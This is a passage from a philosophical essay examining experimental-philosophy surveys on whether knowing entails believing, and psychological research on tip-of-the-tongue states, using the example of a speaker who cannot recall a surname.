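Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel offered a candy bar to passers-by at the University of Wisconsin at Madison for filling in a five-minute questionnaire. Each person read one story and answered one yes-or-no question, either whether the main character knew a certain fact or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

Besides Kate, Ben the absent-minded driver and Juliet the prejudiced professor, the stories featured Jamie and Tim. Jamie has been watching a horror film in which aliens hatch inside taps. She agrees that the plot is unrealistic, but when her friend goes to pour a glass of water, she shouts "Don't do it!" before she has time to think. Tim's wife has been having an affair for two years and has confessed to it. Tim insists that she would never cheat, but he gets anxious when she comes home late. The questions were whether Jamie knew, or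 believed, that only water would come out of the tap, and whether Tim knows, or believes, that his wife is cheating.

| Character | Said "knows" | Said "believes" | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | 87% | 37% | 50 |
| Jamie | 83% | 30% | 53 |
| Juliet | 63% | 23% | 40 |
| Tim | 87% | 67% | 20 |
| Ben | 67% | 50% | 17 |

Across all five stories, 77% attributed knowledge and 41% attributed belief. The gaps for Kate, Jamie and Juliet are too large to be due to chance, but those for Tim and Ben are not. With only thirty answers to each question, a figure of 50% could easily be fifteen points too high or too low.

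Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel wanted to show that Radford's opinion about the examinee is not unusual, so that defenders of the entailment thesis would have to argue for their view. They did not think that majority opinion could settle a philosophical dispute.

Two more stories served as checks. In one, a man watches a tree fall in his back yard, and nearly everyone said he knew it had fallen and believed it had. In the other, a woman is about to receive a late charge because her payment got lost in the post, and nobody said she believed the charge was coming. So respondents were willing to say yes or no to either question when the answer was clear from the story.

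The tree story also counts against the suggestion that people withhold "believe" from Kate because it is too weak a word for someone who knows. If that were the reason, they should have withheld it from the man as well. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tried to rule out the same suggestion with a version in which Kate writes the wrong date, 1613. She cannot know something false, so "believe" is no longer too weak, yet only 27% attributed belief. This result is less useful because Kate studied a different date and only guesses this one, so people have little reason to say she believes it.

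In a third version of the five stories, the question was whether the character *thought* the fact was so. For Ben, Juliet and Jamie, 39% said yes, close to the 34% who said these characters believed it. For Kate, 77% said yes, nearer to the figure for "know". Mark Phelan independently repeated all the versions of Kate's story and got similar results, except that only 50% said she thought Elizabeth died in 1603.

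Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel asked 40 other people, without giving them a story, whether someone can know that something is true without believing that it is true, and 21 said yes. They hesitate to put much weight on this nearly even split because, in their experience, people without philosophical training sometimes also say that one can know things that are false.

They suggest that the five characters may clearly know but be in-between cases of belief, which would explain why the belief figures are neither very high nor close to zero. But respondents could answer only yes or no, so the figures don't show whether each person found the cases unclear or whether people disagreed with one another. Perhaps a third of the people who read about Kate were sure that she believed the date and the rest were sure that she didn't.

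### Asking the same person both questions

Each person in the survey answered only one question, so the results do not directly show that anyone would say both that Kate knows the date and that she doesn't believe it. Rose and Schaffer therefore asked 35 people both questions about her. Eighteen said she knew the date but did not believe it. The order of the questions made no detectable difference.

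Rose and Schaffer also tested whether respondents were mixing points of view. People sometimes speak from someone else's point of view, as when they say that medieval people "knew" that the earth was flat. Respondents might have given their own opinion of what Kate knew, but Kate's opinion of what she believed. Rose and Schaffer asked one group whether Kate "actually" knew and "actually" believed, and 16 of 32 still said that she knew without believing. They asked another group whether Kate *thought* that she knew and *thought* that she believed, and 17 of 33 said that she thought neither. Mixed points of view therefore do not seem to explain the gap between the answers about knowledge and those about belief.

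So far, Rose and Schaffer had strengthened the evidence against the thesis they wanted to defend. Their main reply is that many respondents took "believe" to mean occurrent belief, which Kate lacks on any view. They illustrate this with a deliberately simple calculation. Suppose that everyone who thinks Kate knows the date also thinks she believes it dispositionally, that everyone denies she believes it occurrently, and that half of the respondents understand "believe" in each sense. Then half as many respondents should say she believes it as say she knows it. Half of 87% is 43.5%, not far from the 37% that Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel found. But with only thirty answers, many other assumptions would fit just as well.

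Rose and Schaffer then changed the survey to bring out the dispositional sense. In one version, they asked whether Kate still believed the date in the sense of still holding the information in her mind, even if she could not access it. In another, they added a student, Dave, who had studied with Kate but was sleeping through the exam. Respondents first said whether Dave believed, despite being asleep, that Elizabeth died in 1603, and 83% said he did. They then answered the plain questions about Kate. The counts come from the charts in Rose and Schaffer's draft and match the percentages they published.

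| Questions about Kate | Knows and believes | Knows only | Believes only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 18 | 4 | 3 | 35 |
| With "actually" | 4 | 16 | 2 | 10 | 32 |
| With "believe" explained | 28 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 46 |
| Plain, after the question about Dave | 25 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 53 |

Each change reduced the share of people who said that Kate knew without believing from about half to about a fifth. Jamie's story gave similar results. With "believe" explained, 25 of 40 people said that she both knew and believed, and 20 of 37 said so after a question about a friend who had fallen asleep during the film.

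Joshua Knobe, a philosopher who pioneered such surveys, worried that respondents to the explained version may have adopted the explained meaning of "believe" just for the questionnaire, whether or not anyone ordinarily uses the word that way. One could probably get people to agree that Kate "owned" the date by explaining "owned" in the same words.

This worry would be especially serious in a survey about the Ancona speaker, because the explanation closely describes her situation. Anyone who thinks the surname is still in her memory would have to say that she believes it in the stipulated sense. Their answers would therefore show what they think about her memory, but not whether they would ordinarily call her state belief.

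Rose and Schaffer accept that the worry is legitimate, and they added Dave partly to address it, since his version explains nothing. His version raised the share of people who said that Kate believed the date from 40% to 58%. Still, slightly fewer than half of people attributed both knowledge and belief, and a larger share than before attributed neither.

The question about Dave may also have put pressure on respondents to be consistent. Someone who has just said that a sleeping student believes the date may be reluctant to deny that Kate, who is awake and has written it down, believes it too. Rose and Schaffer could welcome this, because they think the two students believe it in the same sense. But a respondent might reasonably care that Kate has tried to recall the date and failed, whereas nobody has asked Dave for it.

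In a final version, Rose and Schaffer asked whether Kate was "disposed to believe" that Elizabeth died in 1603, and 55% said both that she was and that she knew it. The wording is unfortunate because Audi distinguishes dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe, so a respondent could say yes and still think that Kate did not believe it.

The answers about Dave are the best evidence that ordinary speakers have a dispositional sense of "believe", because nobody had explained the word to the people who applied it to him. It is less clear whether they would naturally use this sense for someone who is awake and trying to remember.

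### Moral judgement and the prejudiced professor

Rose and Schaffer do not think a dispositional sense of "believe" explains the answers about Juliet, whose attitudes conflict all the time, not just for a moment. They suspect that disapproval affected what people said about her. Knobe found in 2003 that moral judgements influence what people say about someone's state of mind, and later work found that people more readily attribute knowledge to someone who behaves badly.

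They therefore wrote a story about a harmless, absent-minded Juliet, who thinks all morning that it is Saturday but drives to work and teaches her Wednesday class as usual. Of the people who read about the prejudiced Juliet, 76% attributed knowledge to her and 19% attributed belief. For the absent-minded Juliet, the figures were 51% and 40%, and the most common answer was that she neither knew nor believed.

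The two stories differ in more than their moral tone. The prejudiced Juliet says what is true but acts against it, while the absent-minded Juliet acts on what is true but thinks the opposite. Respondents may care whether a person would sincerely state a fact, whatever they think of her character. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to treat the five original stories as one phenomenon. Of the three stories with large gaps, only Kate's involves a failure to recall something.

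### A dog, God and a cash register

Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013), in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)*, present four further studies against the entailment thesis. The characters in these studies are God, a cash register, a border collie called Cassie and a student called Karen, according to *Belief through Thick and Thin* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri 2015).

In one story, Cassie barks four times when someone asks her what 2 + 2 is, and 28% of readers said that she knows that 2 + 2 = 4 but does not believe it. In another, Karen's parents taught her that the earth is at the centre of the universe, and she still holds that it does not revolve around the sun. In her physics exam, however, she marks "The earth revolves around the sun" as true and gets full marks. Of the people who read about Karen, 46% said that she knows that the earth revolves around the sun but does not believe it.

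Murray and colleagues wrote these stories to avoid confusion between occurrent and dispositional belief. Nothing prevents Cassie from accessing the information, and the question about her does not concern any particular moment. They conclude that belief requires what they call conviction or mental assent, while knowledge does not. They leave open what assent is, but mention a feeling of conviction as one possibility.

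People's responses to the stories may have other explanations. People may say that a dog or a cash register "knows" a sum, meaning only that it reliably gives the right answer, while doubting that it has beliefs. In Karen's case, "knows that the earth revolves around the sun" could mean that she knows what her physics course teaches, just as someone who rejects a religion can know what its followers believe without knowing that it is true.

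The conviction account implies that Kate does not believe the date she writes, because she does not assent to it. Its implication for the Ancona speaker is less clear. If belief requires silent assent, she cannot assent to the claim that the surname is Ancona until the name comes back to her. If a feeling of conviction is enough, she is strongly convinced that she knows the surname, but not that it is any particular name. A supporter of the account has to say whether a person can have conviction about an answer she cannot bring to mind.

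### Thick and thin belief

Buckwalter and colleagues accept that people often say someone knows without believing, but deny that this refutes the entailment thesis. They think ordinary speakers use "believe" in two senses. To have a *thin* belief, a person need only represent a claim as true and store it as information. A *thick* belief also involves emotion or motivation. For example, the person may be glad that the claim is true, openly affirm it, or act to promote what follows from it.

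Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel begin their paper with a scene from a 1918 Eugene O'Neill play that illustrates the difference. A son explains that his father's ship was lost three years ago and that his father knows this "but he won't believe". The father has the information, so he has a thin belief, but he refuses to accept the loss.

Buckwalter and colleagues propose that knowledge requires only thin belief, and that Murray and colleagues' respondents were denying thick belief. To test this, they gave some people Karen's original story and others a version in which she tells her friends that she cannot deny the evidence that the earth revolves around the sun. This raised the share who said she believes it from 11% to 61%. A third group read the original story but was asked whether "at least on some level" Karen *thinks* that the earth revolves around the sun. Of these, 66% said yes and only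 47% said she knows it. The share who attributed knowledge without belief fell from 37% to 12%.

The results for Cassie were similar but weaker. In the original story, 48% said she believes that 2 + 2 = 4. This rose to 66% when Cassie also barked the answers to help other dogs, and 70% said she thinks so at least on some level. Only 16% of those who read the original said she knows without believing, well below Murray and colleagues' 28%.

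Some people will give almost any combination of answers, so Buckwalter and colleagues needed to decide how many exceptions to tolerate. Earlier studies had found that between 10% and 20% of people will say that someone knows something false. They therefore set a limit of 15% for people who attribute knowledge without belief, reasoning that this would make the entailment thesis about as secure as the principle that knowledge requires truth. The results for Karen (12%), Cassie (8%) and a similar study about God (7%) are all below this limit.

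The phrase "at least on some level" may account for much of the change. When Buckwalter and colleagues added it to the question about knowledge as well, 80% said that Karen knows, compared with 47% without it. The phrase evidently makes people more willing to apply either verb. Buckwalter and colleagues can reply that people attributed belief about as often as knowledge, since 81% said that she thinks so at least on some level, and only 8% attributed knowledge alone. But in the earlier survey, the difference remained when the question used "think" without the phrase. Across the stories of Ben, Juliet and Jamie, 39% said that the character thought the fact was so, and 71% said that the character knew it.

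The phrase "on some level she thinks so" also suggests an inner conflict, like Karen's between her parents and her physics course, or Tim's about his wife. The Ancona speaker has no such conflict about the surname, so it would be odd to say that on some level she thinks it is Ancona. If the name is still in her memory, she has a thin belief as Buckwalter and colleagues define it, but their surveys do not show that ordinary speakers would describe this as believing or thinking.

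*Knowledge Requires Belief* defends a related distinction between belief "as such" and the belief that knowledge requires, which often involve different degrees of conviction. On this view, knowledge does not entail belief "as such", even if it entails the other kind. Whether the entailment thesis is true would then depend on which kind of belief a philosopher had in mind.

Buckwalter and colleagues also support their version of the thesis with an argument about conversation. A listener can challenge an assertion by saying "You don't know that", "That isn't true" or "You don't believe that". They explain all three replies by combining the knowledge norm of assertion with the claim that knowledge requires both truth and belief.

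However, a listener who says "You don't believe that" might only be accusing the speaker of being insincere, which would be a fault even if knowledge did not require belief. The argument also barely applies to the Ancona speaker, because she asserts only that she knows the surname. If a listener replied "You don't believe that", he would be questioning whether she thinks she knows the surname, not whether she believes it is Ancona.

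### "Know" and "believe"

Grammar explains more about the remark "I know it" than about the surveys. Here "it" stands for the surname, or for the answer to the question just asked. People can know names, dates, answers and telephone numbers, but they cannot believe a telephone number in the same way, because what one believes is a claim. In "I believe it", "it" normally refers back to a claim someone has made, and during the block nobody has made one about the surname, so the remark would baffle a listener. "I think it" sounds even worse, because English speakers normally say "I think so", where "so" also refers back to a claim.

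"I believe it" sounds odd from a speaker who cannot currently recall a surname, but the oddity disappears when someone supplies a claim. If a friend asks "Is it Ancona?", she can reply "I believe so" or "I think so", although both sound less than certain. "I believe it" would therefore sound odd before anyone suggested a name even if she did believe that the surname was Ancona. So the oddity is not evidence that she lacks the belief, and it does not favour Radford's view over Rose and Schaffer's.

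This explanation does not apply to the answers about Kate, since both questions stated the whole claim that Elizabeth died in 1603. But people could still have read "Did Kate know that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603?" as "Did Kate know the answer?", and there is no matching question about whether she believed the answer. If so, her correct answer would have raised the figure for knowledge but not the one for belief.

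People probably do not attribute knowledge merely because someone gives the right answer. In one of Buckwalter and colleagues' studies, Sloan has never attended his astronomy class or done any of the reading, and he picks the right value of the gravitational constant at random in a multiple-choice exam. Only 17% of respondents said that he knows it, even when the question included the words "at least on some level". People presumably attribute knowledge to Kate because she studied the date. The gap is also as large for Jamie as it is for Kate, although nobody has asked Jamie a question that her knowledge would answer.

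Most of the gap for Kate must therefore be explained by what people think knowledge and belief are. They may think belief requires confidence or conscious assent, as Rose and Schaffer, and Murray and colleagues, suggest in different ways. Or they may expect belief to show itself more consistently than knowledge, as the capacity-tendency account implies.

### "Think" and "forget"

"Think" is more flexible than "believe". "What do you think her surname is?" can invite a guess, and "I think it's Ancona" usually signals some doubt. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that this flexibility explains why 77% said that Kate thought Elizabeth died in 1603, since some of them may have meant only that she guessed or suspected it.

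Sloan's story casts doubt on part of this explanation. Only 28% said that he thinks, at least on some level, that the value he picked is the best one, and 23% said that he believes it. So even with generous wording, most people do not count a blind guess as something a person thinks. "Suspect" is a better candidate, because Kate has studied the date and has some reason to write this one rather than another. Phelan's figure of 50% also makes it uncertain how much "think" and "believe" differ in her case.

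None of these surveys included a question about forgetting, although "I've forgotten her name" is one of the most natural things the Ancona speaker could say. As Davis, Loftus and colleagues observed, people use "forget" both for losing information and for failing to retrieve it. English speakers also say "I forget her name" in the present tense, which describes the present and doesn't imply anything about whether the name will come back. So if "forget" means failing to retrieve, the speaker can say "I forget her name, but I know it" without contradicting herself.

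"Forget" works similarly with whole facts. It is natural to say that Ben forgot the bridge was closed, and two thirds of the people who read about him said he knows it is closed. If those people would also agree that he forgot, they must think a person can forget something for a while and still know it. A survey could test this by asking both whether Kate had forgotten the date of Elizabeth's death and whether she knew it. People who said yes to both would be using "forget" to mean a failure to retrieve.

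"Forget" is also grammatically closer to "know" than to "believe". One can forget what someone's name is, and one can forget that a bridge is closed only if it is closed. So a person who says she has forgotten a name still treats it as something there is to know. That may be part of why "I know it" follows more easily than "I believe it".

All of this concerns English. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel warn that their results may be specific to one culture. They also cite a small body of research in educational psychology on what students in several countries, including Singapore, Italy and the United States, say about knowledge and belief in the abstract. Some languages use two verbs where English uses "know". Italian has *sapere*, mainly for facts and skills, and *conoscere*, mainly for people and things one is acquainted with. A gap between "know" and "believe" in English therefore need not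 appear between every pair of verbs that translate them.

### From Kate to the Ancona speaker

It is hard to predict how people would answer the same questions about the Ancona speaker. Kate's story gives readers two reasons to deny that she believes the date: she cannot recall it when she tries, and she feels that she is guessing. Only the first applies to the Ancona speaker. If most respondents were reacting to Kate's lack of confidence, more of them should say that the Ancona speaker believes, but the figure should stay low if they were reacting to her failure to recall the date.

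The figure for knowledge might change too. Kate writes down the correct date, so readers can see that her studying had some effect. During the block, the only evidence that the Ancona speaker knows the name is her saying so. Readers may find this enough, or they may think that someone who cannot produce a name does not know it.

Ben is more like her in that he has no doubts and does not use the information when he needs it. Rose and Schaffer suggest that the gap between knowledge and belief is smaller for him because his story describes little of his feelings, so readers are less inclined to think of occurrent belief. A tip-of-the-tongue story would have to describe a strong feeling, though one of certainty rather than panic. Ben is also an imperfect comparison because he is not trying to remember the closure, and would presumably recall it at once if someone mentioned the bridge.

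A survey about the Ancona speaker should ask whether she knew that the name was Ancona while she was searching for it. The question "Did Kate know that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603?" doesn't specify a time, and Kate clearly knew the date when she recited it a few hours earlier. This ambiguity could have raised the figures for both knowledge and belief, but it probably did not create the gap between them, because Kate clearly believed it then too.

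The survey would also have to separate the reader's opinion from the speaker's. Most readers thought Kate would deny knowing the date, whereas the Ancona speaker insists that she knows the surname. A reader might say that she knows only because she says so. It would help to use Rose and Schaffer's method and ask separately whether she actually knew and whether she thought she did. It would also help to add a companion story about the man who never learned the surname but says "I know it" just as confidently.

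The ending also matters. The speaker might exclaim "Ancona!" unaided, agree when a friend suggests it, or never recall the name. If people attributed knowledge only in the first case, they would be judging her state during the block by what happened afterwards. They might be right to do so, because the exclamation is good evidence that the name was in her memory, but an onlooker during the block does not have that evidence.

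## Whether the information is still in memory

Anyone who says that the Ancona speaker knows the surname during the block assumes that it is still in her memory. The main evidence so far has been that the name comes back, but some names never do. Psychologists have looked for other signs by testing what people can report about a word they cannot recall, whether they can pick it out later, and how quickly they relearn it.

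To know this woman's surname, the speaker must have retained the connection between the name and the woman, as well as the name itself. Anyone who has studied a map of Italy has the word "Ancona" in memory, including people who have never heard of her.

### Brown and McNeill's experiment

In *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, Brown and McNeill (1966) induced the state by reading the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "nepotism", to 56 Harvard and Radcliffe students. Students who had a word on the tip of their tongue raised their hands, guessed its first letter and number of syllables, and listed any words that came to mind, separating those that seemed to sound like the missing word from those with a similar meaning. The experimenters then read out the word, and the students marked whether it was the one they had been seeking.

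Students reported the state 360 times. Brown and McNeill scored the guesses in the 233 cases where the student eventually recalled or recognised a word as the right one.

| How the state ended | Cases | First letter guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The student recalled the defined word unaided | 36 | 56% |
| The student recalled a different word, which she had been seeking | 59 | 66% |
| The student recognised the defined word on hearing it | 138 | 42% |
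| Neither recall nor recognition | 127 | Not scored |

The students gave the right number of syllables 57% of the time. Brown and McNeill report the same figure for first letters, but their underlying counts add up to 117 correct guesses out of 233, which is 50%. As a baseline, Brown and McNeill used words the students had listed as similar in meaning, such as "barge" and "houseboat" for "sampan". Only 8% of these began with the right letter, and 20% had the right number of syllables. For words listed as similar in sound, such as "Saipan" and "sarong", the figures were 49% and 48%.

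Students who were not in the tip-of-the-tongue state made no guesses, so the experiment cannot show that people in the state know more about the missing word than other people do. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, regard this as its most obvious flaw. The scoring may also have favoured correct guesses. A student who had guessed that her word began with S would accept "sampan" more readily than one who had guessed B, so any mistaken acceptances would raise the score. Brown and McNeill doubted that students made this mistake. They were reassured by the 36 cases most like the Ancona speaker's, in which the student recalled the defined word before hearing it.

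Brown and McNeill compared memory for words to a set of cards, each with a word and its definition. Someone trying to think of "sextant" has found the right card but cannot read the whole word. The card may record only that the word has two syllables, starts with S and ends with T. Or the whole word may be there, but with middle letters too faint to read until something, such as thinking of "secant", brings them out.

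The difference between an incomplete card and a faint one matters to whether the Ancona speaker knows the surname. If her card is incomplete, part of the name is missing from her memory, and by Martin and Deutscher's standard she would be learning that part, not remembering it, when a friend supplied it. Brown and McNeill suggested, but did not try, reading out an invented word such as "sekrant" to see whether people accepted it. They favoured the faint card because students sometimes recalled the word without help, which they could not have done if letters were missing from the card. The same reasoning applies to a speaker who exclaims "Ancona!" unaided.

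### Other signs of retention

Koriat and Nussinson review many later studies of what people can report about a word they cannot recall. Italian speakers could often give its grammatical gender. Deaf signers who could not produce a sign could usually describe some of its features, such as the hand's shape or position. People who recognised a celebrity in a photograph but could not name him could guess his profession and some features of how his name sounded.

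Some of these reports are better evidence than others. A person could know that a man is an actor without ever having learned his name. Knowing the gender of an Italian noun is better evidence, because the noun's meaning usually does not determine its gender.

Even accurate partial information does not show that the rest is in memory. In one of Koriat's experiments, people learned Hebrew translations of invented words that resembled Somali. When they could not recall a translation, they could still judge better than chance whether it meant something good or bad, strong or weak, active or passive. But this partial knowledge faded more slowly than the ability to recall the translation, so someone may still remember that a word meant something pleasant after the translation itself is gone from memory.

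Yaniv and Meyer (1987) found evidence that does not depend on what people say about the missing word. They had people decide whether strings of letters were words, and also gave them a recognition test. Words that people had just failed to recall from their definitions remained more accessible than control words for up to 30 minutes, especially if the definitions had given them a strong feeling of knowing. Since the control words were presumably in their vocabularies too, the definition seems to have activated the missing word in particular, which is some evidence that people had retained the connection between the two.

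Many of the missing words also come back. Alan Brown (1991), in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, concludes that people resolve about half of these states during the experience. The rate is much higher in everyday life. In a four-week diary study, younger adults recorded an average of 3.9 states and resolved 3.6 of them, and older adults resolved 6.4 of 6.6. These figures may include names that people looked up, and diarists may have forgotten to record some failures, but they suggest that most names people seek in daily life are still in memory.

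Alan Brown also surveyed 79 psychology students about the state during exams. All of them said they had experienced it at least once a semester, and 75% said it happened more often when they were too nervous. This fits Rose and Schaffer's view that panic can mask what an examinee like Kate remembers. But diary studies have not found a strong link between the state and stress, and students may simply notice the state more when marks depend on it.

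### Partial activation or inference

Psychologists have to explain both why a person in a tip-of-the-tongue state cannot recall a word and why she feels that she is about to. On the *direct-access* account, the feeling comes from the stored word itself, which is partly active in her memory. Speakers first settle on a word's meaning and grammar and then retrieve its sound, and in a tip-of-the-tongue state she has completed only the first step.

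Burke and colleagues developed a version of this account in 1991, in which the connections between a word's meaning and its sound weaken with age. Cleary and Schwartz report that people in their eighties have four or five times as many of these states per week as people in their twenties. If the account is right, the Ancona speaker has trouble with the name because one of these connections is weak, and the name stays in her memory throughout.

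Others have suggested that similar words block retrieval of the right one, as when someone looking for "Cornish" keeps thinking of "Congress" and "Corinth". Meyer and Bock (1992), in *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, tested this explanation by following each definition with another word. People retrieved the target more often after a related word than after an unrelated one. If similar words caused the block, hearing one more should have made retrieval harder. The wrong words may instead come to mind because the person is searching hard for the right one.

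On the *inferential* account, the feeling comes from cues that usually accompany knowing an answer, such as how familiar the question seems or how much related information comes to mind. The person makes this inference about her own memory search unconsciously and experiences only the result. In one possible mechanism that Koriat and Nussinson describe, a question activates many candidates that roughly fit it, and these make the answer harder to find while also making it seem near.

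Both accounts allow that the missing word is often in memory, but only the inferential account easily explains how a person could have the same feeling when it is not. Cleary and Schwartz favour the inferential account and say that a consensus has formed in recent years that retrieval does not directly cause the feeling. This may overstate the agreement, since many psychologists who study speech still explain the state as a half-completed retrieval. But a half-completed retrieval could explain why the word fails to come without explaining the feeling. In *Phenomenology*, another chapter of their 2025 book, Cleary and Schwartz say that the mechanisms of retrieval failure are only part of the explanation.

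### When the recalled parts are wrong

Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Tip-of-the-Tongue States and Partial Recollective Experience*, asked whether people in a tip-of-the-tongue state really recall parts of the missing word. According to Scientific American's *That Tip-of-the-Tongue Feeling May Be an Illusion*, college students tried to answer 80 general-knowledge questions with one-word answers. When they could not answer one, they said whether the answer was on the tip of their tongue and gave any partial information they had, such as the first letter.

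Students offered more partial information when they were in a tip-of-the-tongue state, five times as much in one experiment, but it was no more accurate. In experiments where they had to guess the first letter, they were right about 11% of the time in the state and 8% otherwise. Yet they thought their guess was right 58% of the time in the state and 7% otherwise. In another experiment, Huebert and colleagues found a similar illusion about a detail of the context.

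Earlier researchers had found that people recall more about a missing word when they are in a tip-of-the-tongue state, but this finding was partly due to how the researchers counted correct guesses. Suppose someone fails to answer 200 questions and is in the state for 100 of them. She guesses a first letter for 50 of those 100 and for 10 of the others, and one in five of her guesses is right in both groups. As a share of all the questions in each group, she is right 10% of the time in the state and 2% of the time otherwise. As a share of her guesses, she is right 20% of the time in both groups, so she guesses more often in the state but no more accurately.

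It is harder to explain why Brown and McNeill's students were right about half the time and these students only about a tenth. Brown and McNeill excluded cases in which the student never found her word, whereas the later experiments scored guesses against the official answer, whether or not the student had ever known it. But even if all 127 excluded cases counted as wrong, Brown and McNeill's figure would still be 33%. Their students may have known more of the words, or accepted words that matched their guesses. The cases of unaided recall are the hardest to explain away, though there are only 36 of them.

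So the letter A that comes to the Ancona speaker may be a real fragment of the surname, or a common first letter that she has mistaken for one. Even if she is mistaken, she may still have the whole surname in memory.

For his 1998 paper *Illusory Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, Bennett Schwartz mixed unanswerable questions with ordinary ones, and some people felt that answers to the unanswerable ones were on the tip of their tongue. Those answers did not exist, so they cannot have caused the feeling. A defender of direct access could reply that these people were close to recalling some other word, as Brown and McNeill's students were in the 59 cases where they recalled a word whose definition they had not been given. A real word would then have caused the feeling, but these people would still be wrong to say that they knew the answer.

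### What "I know it" is worth as evidence

The feeling is some evidence that the information is still in memory. Scientific American reports earlier research in which people later picked the correct answer from several options 55% of the time if they had been in the state, compared with 42% if they had not. In a 1973 study, people were also better at recalling the answers later if they had been in the state. That result is harder to interpret, because the feeling makes people search longer, and a longer search may turn up an answer that was in memory either way. Recognition tests, which show people the possible answers, largely avoid this problem.

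A difference of 13 percentage points is still modest, and some correct choices on such tests are lucky guesses. If there had been four options, for example, and everyone who had no idea had guessed at random, the scores would mean that people recognised about 40% of the answers that had been on the tip of their tongue and 23% of the others. Someone in the tip-of-the-tongue state would then be more likely to have the answer in memory than someone who was not, but would still probably lack it.

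That calculation is about general knowledge, much of which people have never learned. The Ancona speaker is trying to recall the surname of a woman she knows. If she has used the name for years, she certainly learned it, and the only doubt is whether she has lost it. Her "I know it" is therefore much more likely to be true than a quiz contestant's. But most of the evidence for it is her history with the woman, so a bystander who knew that history could be nearly as confident without hearing her say so.

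People can also lack the feeling of knowing when they do have the information. Koriat and Nussinson cite studies in which people accurately judged the meaning of a rare word while denying that they knew the word at all. Like Radford's Jean, they did not think they had the information.

If the speaker's only reason for thinking she knows the surname is a feeling that is often wrong, she does not know that she knows it, even if she turns out to be right. She may know that she knows it if she also remembers using the name last week.

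### What the feeling is

David Rosenthal gives the most intellectual account of the feeling. He holds that a mental state is conscious only if the person has a further thought that she is in that state. To want chocolate consciously, for example, she must both want it and think that she wants it. The thought must also not seem to her to come from inference. If she concludes that she wants chocolate only because a friend says so, the desire is still unconscious.

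A name that someone can't recall is a potential problem for this theory, because she seems to be conscious of a piece of knowledge without being conscious of what she knows. Rosenthal replies that she is conscious of that knowledge only as the state that contains the name. Calabi draws from his remarks the definition that someone has a word on the tip of her tongue if and only if she is conscious, without inference, that she knows it, but is not conscious of what it is.

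Calabi objects that people sometimes infer that they know the word. In her variant of the Ancona case, the speaker notices that she has the letter A and the idea of an Italian city, and concludes that she would not have these clues unless she knew the name. The definition then implies that the name is not on the tip of her tongue, which is implausible. The experiments by Huebert and colleagues raise a different problem for this inference, because the feeling itself may produce such clues, in which case they are not evidence that she knows the name.

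Dropping the words "without inference" avoids Calabi's objection, but a more basic one remains. When someone is asked for the name of a street, the question may first produce the feeling, which may then lead her to believe that she knows the name. A belief that results from the feeling cannot be what the feeling consists of. Calabi also thinks that the listener trying to repeat a Xhosa word has the feeling while believing that she does not know the word.

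A clearer example is a psychologist who has just read a list of unanswerable questions. One of them might give her the sense that the answer is about to come, although she believes that there is no answer, just as two lines in a visual illusion can still look unequal to someone who has measured them. So the feeling does not require believing that one knows. Brown and McNeill told their students to report the state only if they felt sure that they knew the word. People who feel sure that they know something usually believe that they do, but it is possible to feel sure without believing it.

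A person can also believe that she knows a word without feeling that it is on the tip of her tongue. Alan Brown mentions that Yaniv and Meyer's participants sometimes said that a word was not on the tip of their tongue but rated their feeling of knowing it highly.

If the state is not a belief, it may be a feeling in the ordinary sense, such as familiarity or unease. William James described it as an active gap and said that the gap left by one name does not feel like the gap left by another. The philosopher Jérôme Dokic describes such feelings as diffuse bodily states with a blurred quality. Calabi doubts that anything so blurred could explain why having "Ancona" on the tip of one's tongue is different from having "Treves" there.

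Calabi suggests that, when the person has a conscious clue to the sound, the experience is like perceiving a word in memory, as one can see an object by glimpsing part of it. This explains the difference between "Ancona" and "Treves", and it allows for illusions. But if people's clues are usually wrong, as they were in the 80-question experiments, most of these perceptions are illusory, and the comparison with seeing becomes much less attractive. Calabi is a pluralist, who thinks that only some tip-of-the-tongue experiences are perceptions, that others are beliefs or feelings, and that they share a name because they feel alike.

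Defenders of a conceptual account think that these experiences have something in common: someone who cannot recall a word or name still has in mind what the word means or whose name it is. On this view, the conscious grasp of that meaning is part of the experience, and a feeling of frustration or closeness may accompany it. The account relies on evidence that speakers retrieve meaning before sound. Its defenders add that frustration at not knowing a name is not enough, since a person can be frustrated that she cannot name a capital city she has never heard of, yet not feel that the name is on the tip of her tongue.

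The account plausibly describes part of the experience, but not what is special about it. The man who never learned the surname can have the same woman in mind, and so can someone who knows he was never told her name and has no feeling that it is about to come. Having the woman in mind shows that the speaker knows who she is, but not that the speaker has the surname in memory or believes it is Ancona.

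### Cues and relearning

The students who recalled extra words when Tulving and Pearlstone gave them the category names had not forgotten the word "bomb", but they could not recall without help that it had been on the list. Similarly, the Ancona speaker has not forgotten that there is a city called Ancona, but she cannot connect its name with the woman. The experiment shows that memory can hold such a connection even when an open question does not bring it to mind. It does not show that the students knew, before they received the category names, that "bomb" had been on the list.

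Cues can also come from the surroundings. *Context Got Your Tongue?* (Francisco-Andres, 2026), a master's thesis supervised by Cleary, investigates whether a change of context can help people out of a tip-of-the-tongue state. If a speaker recalled a name after walking into another room, that would be better evidence that she had retained it than if she recalled it after a friend gave her the first syllable, because a new room supplies no part of the name.

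Relearning can reveal memory traces that no cue brings to mind. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later measured how much less effort he needed to learn them again. After a month he still saved about a fifth of the original effort. Part of the saving might have come from syllables he could still recall, but Thomas Nelson (1978) found a saving even for number-word pairs that people had learned but could no longer recall or recognise. They relearned these pairs more easily than they learned new ones.

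The saving shows that some of the original learning remained, but not that the whole fact did. A trace with too little detail to identify which word went with which number could still make the pair easier to relearn. The person also has to see the pair again, so she gets the answer from the page. If the Ancona speaker could recover the surname only in this way, it would be natural to say that she had forgotten it and that some trace made it easier to relearn. Few people would say that she had known it all along. Relearning experiments support the claim that forgetting is often incomplete, but they do little to show that people still know what they have forgotten.

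### Lost memories in mice

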